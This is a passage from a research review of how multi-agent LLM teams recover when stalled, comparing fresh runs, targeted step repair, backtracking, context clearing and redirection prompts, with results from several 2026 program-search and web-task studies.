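The measured benefit of mixing models depends on the baseline. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) tests different models and different personas separately, and reports that varied teams consistently did better than larger teams of identical agents with the same compute. This is good evidence against simply adding copies. But for an operator who already knows which model is best, the relevant baseline is repeated answers from that model. Even a gain over that baseline may not come from discussion,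 since Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed debates did not generally do better than a vote among the same models.

Mixing models is easier to justify when the task has no single right answer. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, mixed teams of equals produced more varied ideas on 20 topics than any single-model team. A weaker model's different answer to an exam question is usually wrong, but its unusual ideas can be valuable because someone can choose among the ideas later.

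Working separately at first protects these differences, but reading other agents' work isn't always harmful. Zhang and colleagues' mixed debates improved even though the agents read one another's answers. Those answers were mostly short, while Ann and colleagues' agents could copy an entire solution. In the mixture of agents, the agent that combined the proposals copied the best one at least 80% of the time on five of seven tasks.

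### Adding a different model late

Nearly all of these teams were mixed from the start, so the experiments don't show whether a new model can restart a stalled team. Li and colleagues came closest to testing this. They had Qwen2-7B combine its own answers to MMLU questions. By 30 answers, more samples no longer reliably helped, and they then added answers from another model. Adding Llama-3.1-8B, which was about as accurate as Qwen, raised accuracy by around 2 points, while adding a model about 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

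The gain from Llama may not be due to variety. In an earlier test, the same aggregator reached 69.0% accuracy with six Qwen answers, 70.7% with three from each model, and 71.3% with six Llama answers. Llama's answers were evidently more useful to the aggregator, so replacing Qwen with Llama might have worked as well as using both. The agents also didn't talk to each other, and Li and colleagues didn't select questions on which Qwen was stuck.

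## Restarting, resetting or redirecting a stuck group

An orchestrator with a stalled team has to decide what the models will read and how much of the team's work to keep, whether or not it brings in a new model.

### What each action leaves in place

| Action | What stays | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Run again from the start | The task, instructions and models | All edits and messages go |
| Return to an earlier state | Work up to that point | Later edits go, and later messages too if the orchestrator removes them |
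| Clear or summarise the context | The current program | Some or all messages go |
| Change the plan | The program and the messages | The agents get a new approach or division of work |
| Call an arbiter or a person | The program and the messages | Somebody else makes the disputed decision |

An action can help only if it changes the cause of the stall. The billing team's reviewer and tester wait for each other because of their instructions, so a fresh run with the same instructions would deadlock again. An arbiter with authority to approve one test run would let them proceed. A person could correct the impossible invoice date that every agent leaves alone.

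When the team keeps discussing time zones, the likelier cause is the record of messages. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to explain how such a record can do harm. If *A* is a good solution, then

P(*A* | task, record) / P(*A* | task) = P(record | task, *A*) / P(record | task)

The record of earlier rounds therefore makes a model less likely to propose fix *A* if the record fits *A* worse than it fits the task in general. For example, four rounds about time zones fit a rounding error badly, so a model that reads them becomes less likely to propose a rounding fix. In tests with Qwen3-8B, two search systems that put earlier solutions into the prompt did worse than the same model without them.

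Clearing the context also deletes useful findings. If the tester has shown that an invoice test still fails with a fixed clock, the orchestrator should pass on that result and leave out the theories. A summary can do this. Summaries also prevented some loops in Duan and colleagues' terminal agents.

Returning to an earlier state saves more of the work, but it can interrupt a run that would have recovered. *PACEvolve* (2026) tested this in a search for mathematical formulas, with ten runs per condition. Backtracking when progress slowed eliminated the worst runs but slightly hurt the best ones. Backtracking also can't undo some actions. For example, restoring the billing program's old files doesn't recall an invoice that an agent has already emailed.

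### Repairing one step or running everything again

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, compared starting a fresh run with repairing a single step. They gave 200 web tasks to teams built with three frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), all using deepseek-v4-flash at temperature 0. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed.

Three human annotators first looked independently for the earliest step with a correctable error that contributed to the failure, and a fourth made the final decision. All three chose the same step in 74% of cases.

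The automatic repair did not use these labels. It worked as follows:

1. Fixed rules check each new step for symptoms, such as a repeated tool call or an answer that no tool result supports.
2. If a rule matches, a language model confirms or rejects the symptom without seeing the correct answer.
3. The program combines that model's confidence with a score for how suitable the step is for repair. If the result is at least 0.5, it stops the run.
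4. The program starts the team again but returns the recorded model and tool results up to the suspicious step, so the agents reach the same point.
5. It adds a message that names the symptom and the evidence, asks for a new decision, and lets the agents continue live.

This is how it compared with the alternatives:

| Method | Attempts per failure | Failures repaired | Recorded API calls |
|---|---|---|---|
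| Targeted repair | 1 | 108 (20.1%) | 1,328 |
| Fresh run | Up to 3 | 37 (6.9%) | 1,021 |
| Fresh run with instructions to reflect on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 23 (4.3%) | 915 |
| Fresh run with a critic's general advice | Up to 3 | 20 (3.7%) | 875 |
| General instruction to re-check a random step | 1 | 20 (3.7%) | 822 |
| General instruction to re-check the last step | 1 | 7 (1.3%) | 715 |

Targeted repair fixed about 81 failures per thousand calls and fresh runs about 36, but these rates don't reliably compare the two methods at an equal number of calls. Fresh runs left 499 failures unrepaired after three attempts each, or at least 1,497 attempts in total, yet the researchers recorded only 1,021 calls. Either many attempts ended before calling the model or the count is incomplete. The prompt for fresh runs also asked only for a final answer and a short note about what evidence would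 be needed, which may have discouraged the agents from looking anything up.

The comparison with a random step is stronger, because both methods replayed the run and intervened once. Choosing a suspicious step and describing its symptom helped, although Luan and colleagues can't separate their effects. Neither change made the team more diverse, since the same model received more specific information. The trial included only failed runs, and the method intervened in all of them, so the trial doesn't show how often the method would interrupt a run that was going well.

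The evidence on loops and lack of progress is thin. This was the main symptom in 69 failures, of which fresh runs repaired three, reflection two and the critic's advice four. The paper gives no separate figure for targeted repair. Annotators also agreed less about this symptom than about any other (kappa 0.37). Under their rule, repetition counts as a loop only once it is clear from the record that the current plan cannot succeed, so one justified retry does not count.

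In one example, an AG2 team had to find Stephen King's home town, the nearest national park and the travel time between them. The team fetched King's Wikipedia page, then requested the page's coordinates and got none, as expected for a page about a person. It then fetched the same page again, and its final output was another request for that page. Every request technically succeeded, so a monitor looking for error messages would have found nothing wrong. A useful intervention would have been to tell the agents that they already had the page and still needed the name of the town.

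### Why a fresh run is the control to beat

If an orchestrator restarts a stuck team with a new persona and the team succeeds, the persona may have helped, but the restart also removed the old messages and gave the model another chance to make different choices. A fresh run with the original prompt and the same number of tokens provides both benefits without the persona. Added diversity therefore has to outperform such a run before it can be credited with restoring progress. In *Worse Together*, nearly half of Opus 5's failed group orders succeeded when rerun unchanged.

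A successful run can also fail by chance when it is repeated. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. An orchestrator should therefore keep the old result until a new run has beaten it. In one fresh run that counted as a repair, the team gave the accepted answer to a question about snow in Chicago but admitted that it had relied on general patterns instead of the data it needed.

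A monitored run that continues without intervention is a weaker control. A trial must also confirm that the run was stuck, which the Cognitive Companion trial did not do.

### One long run or several short ones

Suppose the billing team has 600,000 tokens and has used 100,000 when its orchestrator confirms a stall. The team can use the remaining 500,000 to continue the stalled run or to start five fresh runs of 100,000 each. If every further 100,000 tokens gives the stalled run a 5% chance of repairing the program, and the tests reliably detect a repair, continuing succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.

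How much fresh runs help depends on why the team got stuck. If the team was only unlucky, and each fresh run has an independent 30% chance of success, the probability that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%.

But perhaps programs differ in difficulty. Suppose the team repairs half of them in 60% of short runs, while the other half always take more than 100,000 tokens. A short run still succeeds 30% of the time on average. After one run has failed, though, the chance that the program is an easier one is only 0.2/0.7, or 28.6%, so five fresh runs succeed with probability 0.286 × (1 − 0.4⁵):

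| Assumption | Continue the stalled run | Five fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| The stall was bad luck | 22.6% | 83.2% |
| Half of the programs need a longer run | 22.6% | 28.3% |

If adding a different model gave the stalled team a 27% chance of success, it would seem useful compared with letting the team continue unchanged. Under the second assumption, however, it would still do slightly worse than fresh runs of the original team.

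Real searches also show that the best split depends on the problem. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B repeatedly improve a program, with 512 model calls per run. In ten runs with identical settings, the search reliably packed circles into a square well, but on two other geometry problems several runs stopped at poor scores.

The researchers then divided 512 calls among ten runs, giving more to the runs that looked promising. One of the difficult problems asks for 11 points that form no very small triangle. On that problem, this method averaged 0.874, where 1 equals the best published result, while a search that always revised its single best solution averaged 0.678. Both used the same model and prompt, so the gain came from dividing the calls differently. Part of the gain came from choosing among the runs as they progressed, which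 the billing example does not include.

### Changing direction when the score stops rising

The closest tests of adding diversity after a stall come from program search, in which a language model proposes programs, a scorer tests them, and new proposals build on the best ones. Most of these systems have no conversation between agents, but they respond to a measured lack of progress.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, built a simple example called FlashEvolve:

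1. Two branches work on a problem in parallel. In each, the model writes a program from the problem statement and revises it for six turns, using results from public test cases.
2. The next attempt in a branch starts from the best program that any finished attempt has produced. The model also reads short notes on earlier attempts.
3. If two turns in a row bring no improvement, the attempt ends.
4. If the attempt has not beaten the best program overall, the branch restarts. The model now sees that program's score and a one-line description of its method, but not its code. The prompt asks for a substantially different algorithm.
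5. The restart ends after three turns in a row without improvement. The branch then returns to the best program, which may be a new one, and the process continues until the search has used 600,000 tokens.

The researchers removed the early stopping in steps 3 and 5, the restarts, or both. Each version ran three times on 40 programming-contest problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same token budget:

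| Early stopping | Restarts with a different algorithm | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1,648 |
| Yes | No | 1,665 |
| No | Yes | 1,626 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,626 |

Restarts showed no benefit. The average score was 22 to 39 points lower with restarts, but chance could explain both differences, and the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about 60 points. Asking the model for something different did change its behaviour. The model switched to another family of algorithms in 86% of restarts, compared with 66% of attempts that began from the best program.

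In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues also ran the most important control here, in which every attempt started from the problem statement and had six turns. These fresh attempts averaged 1,560 and FlashEvolve averaged 1,542, so the two did not clearly differ. Writing many programs without revising them scored only 1,426, so a fresh attempt has to be long enough to use its test results.

*AdaEvolve* (2026) reports a much better result for redirection. When progress stalls, a separate model call examines the failed attempts and proposes specific new tactics, which the system adds to later prompts. In one circle-packing run, the score had stayed at 2.541 for eight iterations when the call suggested a standard optimisation routine. The score rose to 2.610 in the next iteration and eventually reached 2.636.

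Without this guidance, the average score over three runs fell from 2.629 to 2.521 on circle packing and from 0.718 to 0.548 on a signal-processing task. Both drops are far larger than the variation between runs. However, the test did not compare the guidance with the same guidance given on a fixed schedule. By the published formula, the system also counts a search as stalled unless at least one step has raised the best score by more than about 35%, so much of the guidance may have gone to searches that were still improving.

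The kind of instruction may explain the different results. *FlashEvolve* prompted for any different algorithm and withheld the best program's code, while *AdaEvolve* proposed a particular method and could apply it to a strong solution. This explanation is tentative because the models and tasks also differed, and *AdaEvolve*'s test covered only two problems.

Other systems change how they search but keep everything they have found. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the best score before and after a fixed number of attempts. If the score has risen too little, a language model writes new rules for choosing which earlier solutions to build on and how to change them.

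The agents in *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) are closer to a working team, with separate workspaces but shared notes and scored attempts. After five evaluations without improvement, an agent receives a prompt to study the best attempts, return to the strongest one and try a fundamentally different approach from there.

Four cooperating agents beat the best of four independent runs on all three tasks in that comparison, so a group can gain from sharing tested solutions. On one of these tasks, making a program run faster, attempts that built on another agent's code improved the best score 17% of the time, compared with 9% for all attempts. But the runs continued until they stopped improving, so the budgets were not equal. On the same task, the team took 596 evaluations to reach its best score, while a single agent took 56. Qu and colleagues tested removing the notes and removing the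 cooperation, but they didn't test removing the prompt to change direction, so its effect is unknown. All the agents also started out identical.

### What an automatic score makes easier

These systems can use a score to detect when progress has stopped and to judge whether a new direction is better. They can also keep the best program while they try something else. In an open discussion, a new agent may have the right answer but fail to persuade the others, or may persuade them of a wrong one.

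But the score has to distinguish between weak solutions. On one of Xu and colleagues' problems, FlashEvolve scored zero in 9 of 18 runs. In each of those nine, the first program it ranked as best had passed no public tests. Later programs that also passed none only tied with it, so the search kept returning to a useless starting point. A score based on few tests can also favour the wrong program. When the model wrote programs without revising them, the rank correlation between their public and hidden scores was 0.45 with one public test and 0.80 with fifty.

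Many group discussions have no such score, but an orchestrator can sometimes find a way to test part of a dispute, as the billing team could by fixing the clock.
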